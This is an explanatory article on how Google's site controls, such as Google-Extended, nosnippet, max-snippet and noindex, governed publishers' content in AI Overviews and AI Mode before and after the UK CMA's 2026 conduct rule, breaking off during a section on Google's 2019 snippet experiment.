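# Why Google's site controls did not allow opting out of AI Overviews before 2026

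## How a web page ends up in a Google AI answer

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows on its search results page. AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search that answers questions in AI-written text with links. Both use web pages that Google has collected for Search. A publisher, meaning anyone who puts content on the web, may want readers to find its pages through Google but not want Google to answer those readers with a summary. Before 2026, Google gave websites several controls over how their content appeared in Search, but none of them blocked only the summaries.

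Google tested AI Overviews in 2023 under the name Search Generative Experience. That October, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable described Google adding links to the test's "answer snapshots" in *Google Search Generative Experience Gains "Supportive" Links In About This Result* (2023). Google launched the summaries in the US as AI Overviews in 2024, according to Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*. AI Mode followed in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment, open first to subscribers of a paid Google plan, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Two months later it was an ordinary tab in Search, and Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) reported that more than 1.5 billion people used AI Overviews.

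On 28 January 2026 the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a consultation on new rules for Google Search. Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, and in October 2025 the CMA had designated it as having "strategic market status", a finding of entrenched market power that allows the regulator to write conduct rules for a single firm. One proposed rule would require Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews. Google responded the same day in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, announcing that it was looking into changes that would let websites "specifically opt out" of the AI features in its search engine. It gave no date or design, and said that any new control must be simple and scalable for website owners and must not leave searchers with a "fragmented or confusing experience".

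By using the word "specifically" in that sentence, Google conceded at most that websites could not opt out of the AI features alone. It pointed out in the same post that some of its older controls already applied to AI Overviews. The CMA imposed its rule on 3 June 2026, and that month Google began testing a separate setting for opting out of only the AI features, which it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

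Judging the older controls requires a standard, and the consultation paper, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), supplies most of one. The CMA wanted controls that withhold content from Google's generative AI without changing the content's position or display in ordinary search in a way that costs the publisher traffic. Its draft rule barred Google from keeping ranking signals whose purpose is to push opted-out content down, and from displaying that content differently elsewhere in Search. Reduced to a test for the AI features inside Search, this means that a real opt-out must

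1. keep content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode,
2. leave the page's listing and snippet (the text under its title in the results) intact, and
3. not lower its ranking.

The CMA's standard is broader because it also covers products outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant. It is slightly less strict on the third point, because the CMA accepted that Google might not be able to control every indirect effect on its ranking algorithm.

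One existing control, a tag called nosnippet, met the first condition but failed the second. It kept a page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it also removed the page's snippet from ordinary results. Google therefore did offer a way out of AI Overviews, contrary to a common complaint, but no control met all three conditions. Understanding why requires knowing what Google does with a page, and in what order.

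### From publication to the index

Suppose a small gardening site publishes an article on clearing weeds from a lawn without chemicals. There is no central registry of web pages, so Google must first discover that the article exists. According to Google's guide to how Search works, it usually does this by following a link from a page it already knows, such as the site's list of new posts, or by reading a list of addresses submitted by the site owner. Googlebot, Google's main web crawler, may then fetch the page. An algorithm decides which sites Googlebot visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. During the crawl, Google renders the page in a recent version of Chrome and runs any scripts, because many sites use scripts to load their text.

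Google next indexes the article. It analyses the text, title, images and video and stores what it finds in the index, its organised copy of the pages it has crawled. Google says the index holds hundreds of billions of pages and other items. If several sites carry much the same article, Google groups the copies and picks one "canonical" version that it may show. It also collects signals about that version, including its language and how usable the page is. Google does not guarantee any of these steps, so it may discover a page and never crawl it, or crawl it and leave it out of the index.

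When someone types a query, Google searches its index for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. If the gardening article ranks well enough, it gets a listing with a title that links to the site. Under the title, Google normally places a snippet, a short piece of text from the page that helps the searcher decide whether to click.

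### From the index to an AI answer

Google adds an AI Overview to the listings for some queries. Its systems are meant to do so when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and they have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to avoid showing overviews for highly sensitive or explicit subjects, and for searches where the web has little good material. It also warned in its March 2025 explainer that breaking news might not get an overview. Because Google makes this choice for each query, the gardening article may support an answer to one query and not be used for the next.

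A web page gets into an answer through grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks a question, Google retrieves web content and gives it to a language model to use in its reply. According to Google's current guide for website owners, its core ranking systems retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the Search index. Its systems then review specific information from those pages and generate a response with links to pages that support it. The model is a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google told the CMA that it trains the models behind these features to give an overview that closely follows the snippets and links returned for the user's query.

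Google draws both the snippet and the AI answer from the same indexed page, after the same kind of ranking, and shows both to the same searcher. This helps explain how one tag came to control both, but it doesn't mean Google had to use the same tag.

Google uses what it calls "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, Google suggests that the extra queries might cover herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The gardening article might rank low for the original question but near the top for the query about chemical-free removal, and so reach the answer through that query. The page's ranking for the obvious query therefore doesn't show a site owner whether the page is used in an overview.

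AI Overviews use Google's existing systems to retrieve and rank pages, according to an account from Google in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*. Google runs a normal search with a few fan-out queries, and the AI feature combines the results into a summary. AI Mode handles longer questions and carries context from one to the next. It also draws on other sources, including Google's Knowledge Graph (its database of facts) and shopping data. Because the two features may use different models and techniques, they can show different links for the same query.

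To appear as a supporting link in AI Overviews or AI Mode, a page had to be in Google's index and "eligible to be shown in Google Search with a snippet", according to Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*. The guide set no other technical requirements. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Docs On Using AI Generative Content & AI Search Features* (2025) reported the guide as new on 22 May 2025, and Search Engine Land pointed out at the time that meeting the requirements did not guarantee a link.

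Under this eligibility rule, a page could not appear as a supporting link in an AI answer if the site had refused a snippet, though allowing a snippet did not guarantee that the page would appear. Read strictly, the rule covers only the links shown with an answer and does not settle whether Google might still use the text of an unlinked page. Google's reply to the CMA is better evidence on that point, because the company undertook that Search would not use pages marked nosnippet to create AI Overviews. The CMA understood the tag to work for AI Mode as well.

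Under the current version of the guide, the site must also be included in generative AI features through the new setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Until Google added that setting, any page that qualified for a snippet also qualified for an AI answer.

### Four uses of one page

So far, Google has used the gardening article as a listing, as a snippet, and as grounding for an AI answer. A fourth use is training, which happens separately, before the AI answer is generated. Training uses a very large body of text to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning then adjusts a trained model for a particular job. The CMA distinguishes between training Google's general models, such as the Gemini family, and fine-tuning the models derived from them for use in Search.

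People often confuse grounding with training, but the difference determines what a control can achieve. A model that Google finished training last year contains nothing from an article published this morning, but grounding can put that article into an answer as soon as it is indexed. A site that withheld its text only from training could therefore still find the article in an AI Overview this afternoon. Google made a similar point to the CMA when it was resisting an opt-out from fine-tuning. It argued that a model working only from its training would be static, often outdated and prone to making things up, and that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information rather than what current information to display. Google had an interest in this argument, but the part about freshness follows from how the system works.

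Each of the older controls acted on its own combination of these uses:

| Control | Listing | Snippet | Grounding in Search AI features | Training of Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noindex | removed | removed | stopped | not its purpose |
| nosnippet | kept | removed | stopped | not its purpose |
| Google-Extended | kept | kept | not affected | stopped |

Google-Extended, a name that sites can put in their robots.txt file, also stops grounding in some Google products outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant. Google told the UK Parliament in written evidence that using it does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search. It therefore met the second and third conditions of the test but failed the first, which is the opposite of the problem with nosnippet. The table has no row in which only the grounding stops and the listing and snippet stay.

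Google now treats that combination as possible. Its help page for the 2026 setting, *Search generative AI control*, separates the uses in much the same way. Google no longer uses an excluded site's content as input for AI answers in Search, and the setting does not affect the site's place in other parts of Search. An owner who also wants to limit training must use Google-Extended.

### Where a site states its wishes

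A site can give Google these instructions in two places. The first is robots.txt, a plain text file in the site's root directory that follows a published internet standard. Googlebot checks it before fetching pages. A rule names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may not enter, so robots.txt suits whole sites and directories. The second is the page's own HTML, where the owner can add tags such as noindex and nosnippet. These suit single pages or parts of a page, and Googlebot reads them only after fetching the page.

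The CMA notes that Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, to gather content for ordinary listings, for AI features in Search, for AI services outside Search and for developing the models behind them. A robots.txt rule that blocks Googlebot therefore blocks the crawl for all four uses. A site that wants to permit only some of them has to let Googlebot in and rely on instructions about what Google may do with the content afterwards.

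The order also matters for owners who combine the two methods, because if robots.txt stops Googlebot from fetching the gardening article, Googlebot never reads a nosnippet tag inside it. Google tells owners whose content still appears in AI features despite a tag to check first that the tag is visible to Googlebot, using a tool that displays the HTML the crawler received.

A tag that is in the article from the start takes effect with the first crawl, but one added later does nothing until Googlebot returns and Google processes the change. Google warns that crawling can take from several days to several months, although owners can request an earlier visit. The delay may not matter much for an article on lawn weeds, but a news publisher that decides on Tuesday to withdraw Monday's story from AI answers could lose most of the story's readers before the tag works.

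## What Google's rules said about Google-Extended

Google introduced Google-Extended on 28 September 2023, less than three months after it opened a public discussion on new controls for publishers. Google's announcement, *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023), described it as a way for websites to choose whether to "help improve Bard and Vertex AI generative APIs" and the future models behind them. Bard was the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, and Vertex AI is the service Google uses to sell its models to software developers. The announcement did not mention Search, although Google was already testing the forerunner of AI Overviews there.

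The control is a name that a site owner writes in robots.txt. Blocking a whole site takes two lines:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The first line gives the name the rule applies to, and the slash in the second stands for every page on the site. An owner can also restrict the rule to certain addresses. The sample in Google's list of crawlers blocks an archive directory but allows one page inside it. A news publisher could use the same method to withhold its back catalogue from Gemini while offering today's stories, or the reverse. In its January 2026 consultation paper, the CMA called Google-Extended less granular than noindex and nosnippet because Google applies it through robots.txt rather than tags in the page. A robots.txt rule can cover a single page but not a single paragraph within it.

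### A name without a crawler

The name after "User-agent" in robots.txt usually belongs to a crawler. For example, GPTBot, which OpenAI introduced in August 2023, is a program that visits websites to collect training material, and a site that blocks it is telling it to stay away. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Google explained in the same list that it crawls under its existing names and uses Google-Extended only "in a control capacity".

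So if the gardening site adds the two lines to its robots.txt file, Googlebot still fetches the article about weeds. Google indexes and ranks it as before, and searchers still see its title and snippet. The block takes effect later, when another Google system would use the stored copy. If someone asks the Gemini assistant how to clear a lawn, Google should not give the article to the model. It should also not train future Gemini models on the article. But if the same person types the question into Google Search, Google can still use the article in an AI Overview.

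Google generally keeps its copy of a robots.txt file for up to 24 hours, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade site PPC Land. It can therefore pick up a new block within about a day, without revisiting every page as it must for a new tag. The block is not retroactive, however. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to its search AI models.

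A site owner also has little means of checking that a Google-Extended block works. If GPTBot ignores a rule, its visits show up in the site's server log. Google-Extended never appears in a log, and Googlebot keeps visiting whether or not the site has blocked Google-Extended, so the owner has to trust Google to apply the choice after collecting the page.

Many people nonetheless took Google-Extended for a crawler. An early Search Engine Roundtable article made this mistake in its headline, *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI*, although it quoted Google's explanation that the name has no crawler of its own. The article also noted that Google already had another such name, Googlebot-News. Google called Google-Extended a "standalone product token", a term Search Engine Journal described as non-standard for publishers used to thinking about user agents, the names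 by which crawlers identify themselves.

The CMA noted that if Google ran separate crawlers for search and AI, publishers could refuse some uses at the moment of crawling. Google-Extended shows that Google could also let publishers refuse some uses without a second crawler. From September 2023, Google collected a page once, and publishers could use Google-Extended to keep it in Search while withholding it from certain other products.

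### How Google reworded the rule

Google first revised its description in February 2024, when it renamed Bard. It replaced "Bard" with "Gemini Apps" and added the sentence "Google-Extended does not impact a site's inclusion or ranking in Google Search." According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024), Google added the sentence because of feedback from publishers. According to the same article, Google-Extended did not control what appeared in Search Generative Experience, the test version of AI Overviews. Google had therefore left its AI summaries outside the control before it launched them as AI Overviews.

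Google made the next revision on 25 April 2025. The *Changelog* for its crawling documentation gives the purpose as "additional specificity and clarity", again following publisher feedback. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* printed the old and new texts together. In the old text, Google wrote that sites could decide whether they "help improve" Gemini Apps and the Vertex AI services, and mentioned grounding only for Grounding with Google Search on Vertex AI, which lets developers supply a model with material from Google's index.

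In the new text, Google named two uses that a site could refuse. One was training "future generations of Gemini models that power Gemini Apps" and the Vertex AI interface. The other was grounding in Vertex AI and Gemini Apps. Google had not previously said explicitly that a block also stopped it from using a site's pages to ground answers in Gemini Apps. The earlier phrase "help improve" was vague enough to include this use, so the revision does not prove that Google changed its practice in April 2025.

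One rule covered both training and grounding, so a site could not refuse training and remain available as a source for the assistant's answers. Many respondents to the CMA's consultation asked for separate controls. Google objected that publishers could then "free-ride" by keeping the traffic from grounding while refusing the training that makes the products possible. In its final decision of 3 June 2026, the CMA did not require separate controls because it had seen no evidence that they were needed to address its concerns about AI services outside Search.

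In April 2025 Google also changed its assurance about Search, writing that Google-Extended does not affect a site's inclusion and is not "used as a ranking signal". This is slightly narrower than the 2024 wording, which ruled out any effect on ranking, because it excludes only the direct use of the block as an input. Google presented the change as a clarification, and nothing suggests that it began to rank blocked sites lower.

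There is little outside evidence on this point. Rijo cites work by Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of Wharton, who found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman counted Google-Extended among those crawlers but did not study it separately, so the loss is weak evidence about Google's ranking.

### Why the block did not reach AI Overviews

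Google treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Search, and it never offered Google-Extended as a control for Search. In its August 2025 guide for site owners, Google wrote that AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions". It told owners to use robots.txt rules for Googlebot to manage crawling for Search, and the preview controls or noindex to limit what Search showed. It recommended Google-Extended for training and grounding "in some of Google's other systems". Google's overview of its crawlers likewise lists Googlebot under Search and Google-Extended under Gemini.

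This division is confusing because "Gemini" is the name of both an assistant, which is outside Search, and a family of models, which generate answers in both the assistant and AI Overviews. For grounding, whether Google-Extended applies depends on the product in which the answer appears, not on which model generated it.

The assistant and AI Overviews both use material from the Search index, so the source of the material does not explain why Google-Extended covers only the assistant. In the April 2025 text, Google defined grounding as "providing content from the Google Search index to the model at prompt time", which is also a fair description of what happens in an AI Overview. If the gardening article's site blocks Google-Extended, the article stays in the Search index. Google then withholds it from the assistant when answering a question about weeds, but the block does not apply to an AI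 Overview on the same subject.

This weakens the simplest technical explanation, that Google could not keep a page in its index for ranking while withholding it from a model. Google was already doing so for the assistant and for Vertex AI customers. The same filter would not necessarily have been easy to add to Search, where the AI features and the ordinary results share a page and a set of ranking systems. Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product and not a collection of separable features, but that argument is specific to how Search is built and doesn't rule out the basic operation elsewhere.

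The CMA classified these products the same way when it designated Google in October 2025. It counted AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Google's general search services and left out the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI. Yet it later required a control for the AI features inside Search. The classification therefore explains why Google-Extended did not apply to AI Overviews, but not why Google provided no equivalent control for them.

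On a page about keeping content out of AI Overviews, which Search Engine Journal quoted, Google told site owners that Google-Extended does not control how their pages appear in Search and that they should use other methods. Some advice to site owners gets this wrong. For example, a crawler profile on aipaypercrawl.pages.dev lists AI Overviews among the features that a Google-Extended block covers, and attributes this to Google's documentation. A site whose owner follows this advice stays in AI Overviews and AI Mode but is removed from the Gemini assistant, which might have linked to it.

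Rijo reports that a December 2025 count by the software company BuzzStream found that 46 of 100 leading news sites in the UK and the US blocked Google-Extended. BuzzStream later found that 92.3% of the top news sites with the block still appeared as sources in AI answers. That result fits Google's rules but is a weak test of them, because BuzzStream counted AI Overviews and AI Mode together with Gemini and ChatGPT, an OpenAI product that Google-Extended does not affect.

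### Which models the block kept content out of

Google-Extended's effect on training is harder to determine than its effect on grounding. AI Overviews uses a customised Gemini model, so a publisher's text could enter it both when Google trained a general Gemini model and when Google fine-tuned that model for Search.

The April 2025 text fits the first stage fairly well. A site could keep its content out of future Gemini models that power the assistant. If Google builds its Search model from one of those, the Search model also starts without that content. At the second stage, the text did not oblige Google to keep blocked content out of a model fine-tuned only for Search, because that model does not power the assistant. The phrase "other systems" in the guide for site owners also suggested that Search was exempt, and testimony in a US court in May 2025 had pointed to a similar gap.

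In its January 2026 paper, the CMA accepted that Google-Extended covered the training of Gemini models and grounding in related applications. It found a "lack of clarity" about the control's scope because it could not establish whether the control also applied to other AI-generated content outside Search. It made no finding at that point about the models inside Search.

The CMA's draft rule proposed controls over training and grounding outside Search, but only over grounding inside it. During the consultation, many respondents wanted fine-tuning included. Some feared that Google would respond to an opt-out from grounding by fine-tuning its Search models on the same material. Google later confirmed that it could feasibly ensure that content blocked through Google-Extended "would not be added back" when it fine-tuned the models used exclusively for AI answers in Search. The quoted words are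 the CMA's paraphrase of Google, but they imply that content absent from general training could return during fine-tuning.

The CMA then extended its final rule to fine-tuning. According to PPC Land's account of the decision, the CMA regarded Google-Extended as already covering the training of the models behind the answers that UK users see. Google could extend this control, so it did not expect to build a new one for training. By June 2026, the block already applied to general training, but Google still had to extend it to fine-tuning for Search. Google's earlier documentation had been less clear about what the block covered.

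This fits the help page for the 2026 Search Console setting, where Google directs site owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit the training of the models behind AI answers in Search. A mid-2026 copy of the older guide still described Google-Extended as a control for "other systems". The two pages are compatible if "other systems" refers only to where Google-Extended stops grounding, though an owner who read both could reasonably have thought one was wrong. Blocking training would still affect Search, because content that Google leaves out of a general Gemini model is missing from every product built on that model.

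Google has since rewritten the documentation. The CMA had decided that Google should describe the scope of its controls in a "product-agnostic" way, without tying the description to particular products that soon change. Google agreed but opposed a duty to list every product as well, and the CMA dropped the list. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* that Google published a separate page on Google-Extended, written on this principle, on 24 November 2026. On 2 December, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* that Google had removed the old guide, along with the page that used the phrase "other systems".

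Google stated in November that it had not changed how it honours Google-Extended. That seems right for most of the history, since Google described each revision from 2024 onwards as a clarification and no evidence contradicts this. The exception is protection from fine-tuning for Search, which Google was still discussing in June as something it could feasibly provide. Google did not say in its November statement whether or when it had begun to provide it.

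*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google also intends to support a shared signal that the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is considering for refusing AI training. Like Google-Extended, a signal limited to training would not affect grounding in AI Overviews.

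## What Google's rules said about nosnippet, noindex and blocking the crawler

For AI answers in Search, Google referred site owners to the instructions that already governed ordinary results. Four of them go in the page itself: nosnippet, max-snippet, data-nosnippet and noindex. Owners could also block Googlebot with robots.txt. Each of these controls could limit or end a page's use in AI Overviews, but each also limited or removed the page's ordinary listing.

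### nosnippet

An owner who wants no text from a page to appear under its title in the results adds one line to the page's HTML:

```
<meta name="robots" content="nosnippet">
```

A tag that uses the word "robots" applies to every search engine, and replacing that word with "googlebot" limits the instruction to Google. A PDF has no HTML to hold the tag, so the server can send the same instruction in an HTTP header, which is technical information sent with the file. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) gives the header as `X-Robots-Tag: nosnippet`. The instruction works page by page, but one rule in the server's configuration can apply it to a whole site.

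According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, the nosnippet tag removes a page's text snippet and any video preview from web search, Google Images, Discover, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The title and link stay, and Google may still show a thumbnail image. The tag also prevents Google from using the content "as a direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode".

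An earlier version of this rule was narrower. In April 2024, Google promised only that the overviews in its test version would not show content blocked with nosnippet, which left open whether the model could read the page and paraphrase it. By 5 March 2025, when Google added AI Mode to the specification, the rule covered using blocked content as an input, according to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025).

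Google has not defined "direct input". The phrase clearly covers grounding but may not cover training, since a model trained on an article months earlier could draw on it without receiving it again.

Google gave the CMA a more concrete assurance in reply to a formal request for information. Google told the CMA that content on pages marked nosnippet would not appear in AI Overviews, and that Search would not use such content "for creating AI Overviews or displaying alongside" them. The quoted assurance mentions only AI Overviews, so site owners had to rely on the public specification for AI Mode.

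Site owners also had few ways to check whether nosnippet worked. The CMA noted that Google did not tell publishers how often their content appeared in AI Overviews, and that collecting results automatically would breach Google's terms of service. Owners could search by hand, and a link to a nosnippet page in an overview would suggest that the control had failed, but the absence of a link would not prove that Google had kept the page's text from the model.

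### max-snippet and data-nosnippet

With max-snippet, an owner sets the greatest number of characters that Google may show from a page:

```
<meta name="robots" content="max-snippet:50">
```

The max-snippet rule limits the length of a page's snippet in search results. A value of 0 has the same effect as nosnippet. Google chooses the length if the value is -1 or there is no tag, and it ignores the rule if it can't read the value as a number. The rule also limits how much of the content Google may use as a direct input for AI features.

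Google does not apply the max-snippet limit where the publisher has separately given permission, either in a licence agreement or by supplying structured data. Structured data consists of machine-readable labels in a page's code that identify, for example, a recipe's ingredients and cooking time. Google can show a recipe from these labels even if max-snippet would cut the text short. Only certain description fields remain subject to the limit. In the specification, this exception directly follows the sentence on AI features, so it appears to apply to them too. An owner who wants to withhold such details has to remove them from the structured data.

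The third preview control works on passages. An owner adds the data-nosnippet attribute to a section of the page, and Google leaves that section out of snippets:

```
<p>Weeds compete with grass for light and water.</p>
<div data-nosnippet>
  <p>Our method for clearing them has five steps.</p>
</div>
```

In this example, Google could show the first sentence in a snippet but not the second. The attribute works only on span, div and section elements. Writing `data-nosnippet="false"` still hides the passage, because Google ignores the value. If the owner forgets to close the div, everything after it disappears from snippets too. Google advises against using a script to add the attribute to existing text or remove it, because Google may read the page before the script runs. Google can still use structured data inside a marked passage.

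### noindex and a block on Googlebot

The noindex tag is written like nosnippet, but with `content="noindex"`, and can also be sent as an HTTP header. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, once Googlebot reads the tag, Google drops the page from its results entirely, even if other sites link to it. This also removes the page from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Noindex suits an internal document or an out-of-date price list, but not an article that needs readers from Search.

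A site can instead refuse Googlebot in robots.txt, using the same format as a Google-Extended block:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /
```

This rule can also cover a whole site or only part of it. Google applies each robots.txt file only to the host that serves it, so a news publisher with its recipes on a separate subdomain needs a second file there.

Blocking the crawler in robots.txt stops Google from fetching a page, but Google may still list it, because listing is controlled by noindex. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns that the file "is not a mechanism for keeping a web page out of Google". If another site links to the gardening article, Google can learn its address and the wording of the link without opening the page, and may then list the address with no description under it.

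Combining noindex with a crawler block doesn't help, because the block prevents Googlebot from seeing the noindex tag, just as it does with nosnippet. The page's address may then stay in the results until the owner lifts the block and Googlebot visits the page. Putting noindex in robots.txt doesn't solve this, because Google does not support it there.

Blocking Google's crawler should keep a page out of AI answers as effectively as noindex does. Google gets no new text from the page to give to a model, and a page listed only by its address can't be a supporting link, because supporting links must be eligible for a snippet. But the site also loses its ordinary snippets, and perhaps its listings. The CMA concluded that publishers had "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their content.

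### One instruction for two uses

A publisher who wanted readers from Search but no AI summaries needed to allow the ordinary snippet and refuse the AI answer. Publishers could not do this with nosnippet, because it blocked both, and without it Google could show both. Nor could a site willing to supply AI answers refuse only the snippet. The max-snippet rule also set a single limit for both uses.

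Publishers could not combine tags to opt out of AI Overviews and keep their ordinary snippets. When two instructions conflict, Google applies the more restrictive one, so a page with both `max-snippet:50` and `nosnippet` gets no snippet. Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features* reported in January 2026 that publishers who used these tags to limit AI features also lost their ordinary snippets.

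Site owners also could not address the robots meta tag to AI features alone. Apart from the general "robots", Google recognises only two names in the tag, googlebot and googlebot-news, so a nosnippet tag addressed to Google-Extended would do nothing. A site can use googlebot-news to refuse a snippet in Google News while keeping the full one in web search, so Google already allowed one instruction to have different effects in different products. A third name for AI features would have fitted the existing syntax, but it might have been harder to apply because AI Overviews, unlike Google News, share a results page with ordinary snippets.

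Google designed these tags for text previews, years before it offered AI answers. Until 2019, site owners could only allow a snippet or refuse one. On 24 September that year, Google (2019) announced max-snippet and data-nosnippet, along with limits on image and video previews, to let sites decide "how much or which text" Google could use for snippets. It introduced the page-level settings in October and planned to apply data-nosnippet later in the year.

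The October release coincided with a new press copyright law in France. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's New Snippet Controls Rolling Out* (2019) reproduced a notice from Google saying it would change how it previewed European press publications for people in France, following the law and "what publishers specify". A character limit was sensible when the question was how much of an article Google would display. It fits an AI answer less well, because a model can convey the substance of an article without displaying any of its sentences.

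In 2019, the tags already governed both the text under a title and featured snippets, which are boxed extracts that answer the searcher's question directly. Google wrote that owners who wanted a guaranteed way to keep their pages out of the box had to use nosnippet, which also removed the ordinary snippet. When AI Overviews arrived, Google applied the same rule to them.

This history supports product design as an explanation for how the bundling began, but product design explains less well why the bundling lasted. Google revised the nosnippet rule to cover its test overviews by April 2024 and again to add AI Mode in March 2025. Its guide for site owners listed the same controls in August 2025 and still did in May 2026, shortly before the separate setting appeared. Google gave no reason in this documentation for not offering a separate tag.

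Google defended nosnippet in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), citing the tag as an example of its long-standing support for giving publishers "meaningful control". The CMA had already rejected that view in its January paper, reasoning that searchers use the snippet to decide whether to click. It cited research by Google in which removing this kind of detail cut traffic by nearly half. The CMA also thought nosnippet was likely to affect a page's ranking, though Google's specification mentions no such effect and the CMA's published text does not explain how it would happen. If the CMA was right, nosnippet failed the third condition of a real opt-out as well as the second.

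### Could a site keep a harmless snippet?

Because data-nosnippet applies to individual passages, it seems to offer a way around the bundling. The gardening site could mark its step-by-step method and leave the introduction unmarked. Google would take the ordinary snippet from the introduction, and the owner would hope the model never received the method.

Google's rules support the first part of this plan, since Google promises not to show marked text in a snippet. They are much less clear about what the model receives. Google's guide for site owners lists data-nosnippet among the ways to limit "the information shown" from a page in Search, and its advice on content that still appears in AI features covers all the preview controls. This suggests that the attribute has some effect on AI answers. In the specification, however, Google mentions direct input only under nosnippet and max-snippet.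 Under data-nosnippet, it mentions snippets but not AI. Its assurance to the CMA covered pages marked nosnippet, not marked passages. Google could let the model read the hidden method without breaking the literal terms of any of these statements.

Even if Google did withhold the marked text from the model, the page would remain eligible for AI answers, which could still use the introduction and link to the article. The ordinary snippet would also get worse. Google chooses snippet text to suit each query, according to its *Control your snippets in search results*, so someone who searches for a way to remove dandelions might have seen the sentence about dandelions. With the method hidden, Google would have only the general introduction to choose from.

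An owner could go further by marking the entire article and writing a bland summary in the meta description, a short text in the page's code. Google sometimes uses this description as the snippet, but only if it might describe the page more accurately than the page's own text, so the owner can't count on it. Google's rules also don't specify whether it may use the description to ground an AI answer, or whether a page whose visible text is all marked is still eligible for a snippet.

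A small max-snippet value has firmer support in the rules, because Google says explicitly that the limit applies to AI input. If the gardening site set it to 50, the model should receive very little of the article. But a low limit protects a simple fact less than a long argument, because a short passage can hold the whole answer. The sentence "Pull lawn weeds after rain, when roots come loose." is 50 characters long, and an overview could pass on that advice in full.

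Google's specification applies the limit to each search result and notes that one URL may appear as several results on the same page. For a single AI answer, Google can retrieve the same article through several fan-out queries. Google also does not say whether the model may use 50 characters in total or 50 for each query, or whether they must be the same characters that appear in the ordinary snippet.

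Google also does not give a max-snippet value above zero that would keep a page out of AI answers. It gave no exact figure for featured snippets in 2019 either, because the minimum amount of text they needed varied by language, and it suggested that site owners experiment with lower limits. An owner who tried this with AI Overviews would shorten the page's ordinary snippet at every step. Only a value of 0 has a documented guarantee of exclusion, and it removes the snippet completely.

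### How long a change took

Each change to these tags, including a reversal, also took effect only after Googlebot returned to the page, which could take days or months. Blocking Googlebot could stop new crawling within about a day.

For urgent cases, Google offered a tool in Search Console that temporarily hid a page from its results. The CMA said it worked much like noindex, but faster than waiting for a new crawl. Because the tool also hid the ordinary listing, a news publisher could not use it to withdraw a story from AI answers while keeping it in Search.

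Google later objected to page-level opt-outs, citing the burden of repeated crawling. But nosnippet already worked on single pages and depended on the same crawling. In its final decision, the CMA noted that Google offered comparable page-level control elsewhere and said it had seen no evidence that page-level opt-outs would require more crawling.

### The controls compared

The table shows the rules as of January 2026, before Google released its separate setting. "Not stated" means that Google did not mention that use in its rule for the control. Two entries are inferences. A noindex page should be unavailable for grounding in the Gemini assistant, because Google defined that grounding as supplying content from the Search index. A block on Googlebot should keep newly crawled text out of training, because Googlebot also collects material for developing models. The block would not remove text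 Google had already used, and Google could still find copies in open-source datasets, which the CMA later declined to bar it from using.

| Control | Ordinary listing | Ordinary snippet | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Grounding in the Gemini assistant | Training of Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nosnippet, or max-snippet:0 | kept | removed | stopped | not stated | not stated |
| max-snippet above 0 | kept | limited to the set length | input limited, method of counting unclear | not stated | not stated |
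| data-nosnippet | kept | marked passages left out | page still eligible, use of marked passages unclear | not stated | not stated |
| noindex | removed | removed | stopped | stopped (inferred) | not stated |
| Googlebot blocked in robots.txt | bare address may remain | removed | stopped | stopped for newly crawled text | stopped for newly crawled text (inferred) |
| Google-Extended blocked in robots.txt | kept | kept | not affected | stopped | stopped for future models |

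## What experiments show about the cost of losing a snippet

Whether nosnippet was a good way to leave AI Overviews depended on how many clicks a page loses without its snippet and how many it loses when an AI Overview appears above it. Researchers have measured the loss from AI Overviews fairly well. The usual figure for the loss from removing a snippet comes from an experiment that Google ran for a different purpose, several years before AI Overviews existed.

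### Google's 2019 experiment

In early 2019 Google was lobbying against Article 11 of a proposed EU copyright directive. In Google's view, the article could stop search engines from showing even very short extracts of news stories without a contract with the publisher. Google's *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*, published on 7 February, described an experiment in the EU that imitated the effect of such a rule. Google tested showing only URLs, very short fragments of headlines and no preview images. It also tested a "moderate" version that showed "the publication title, URL, and video thumbnails", which reduced traffic to news publishers by 45%. Google wrote that every version caused a substantial loss of traffic but gave no figure for the others.

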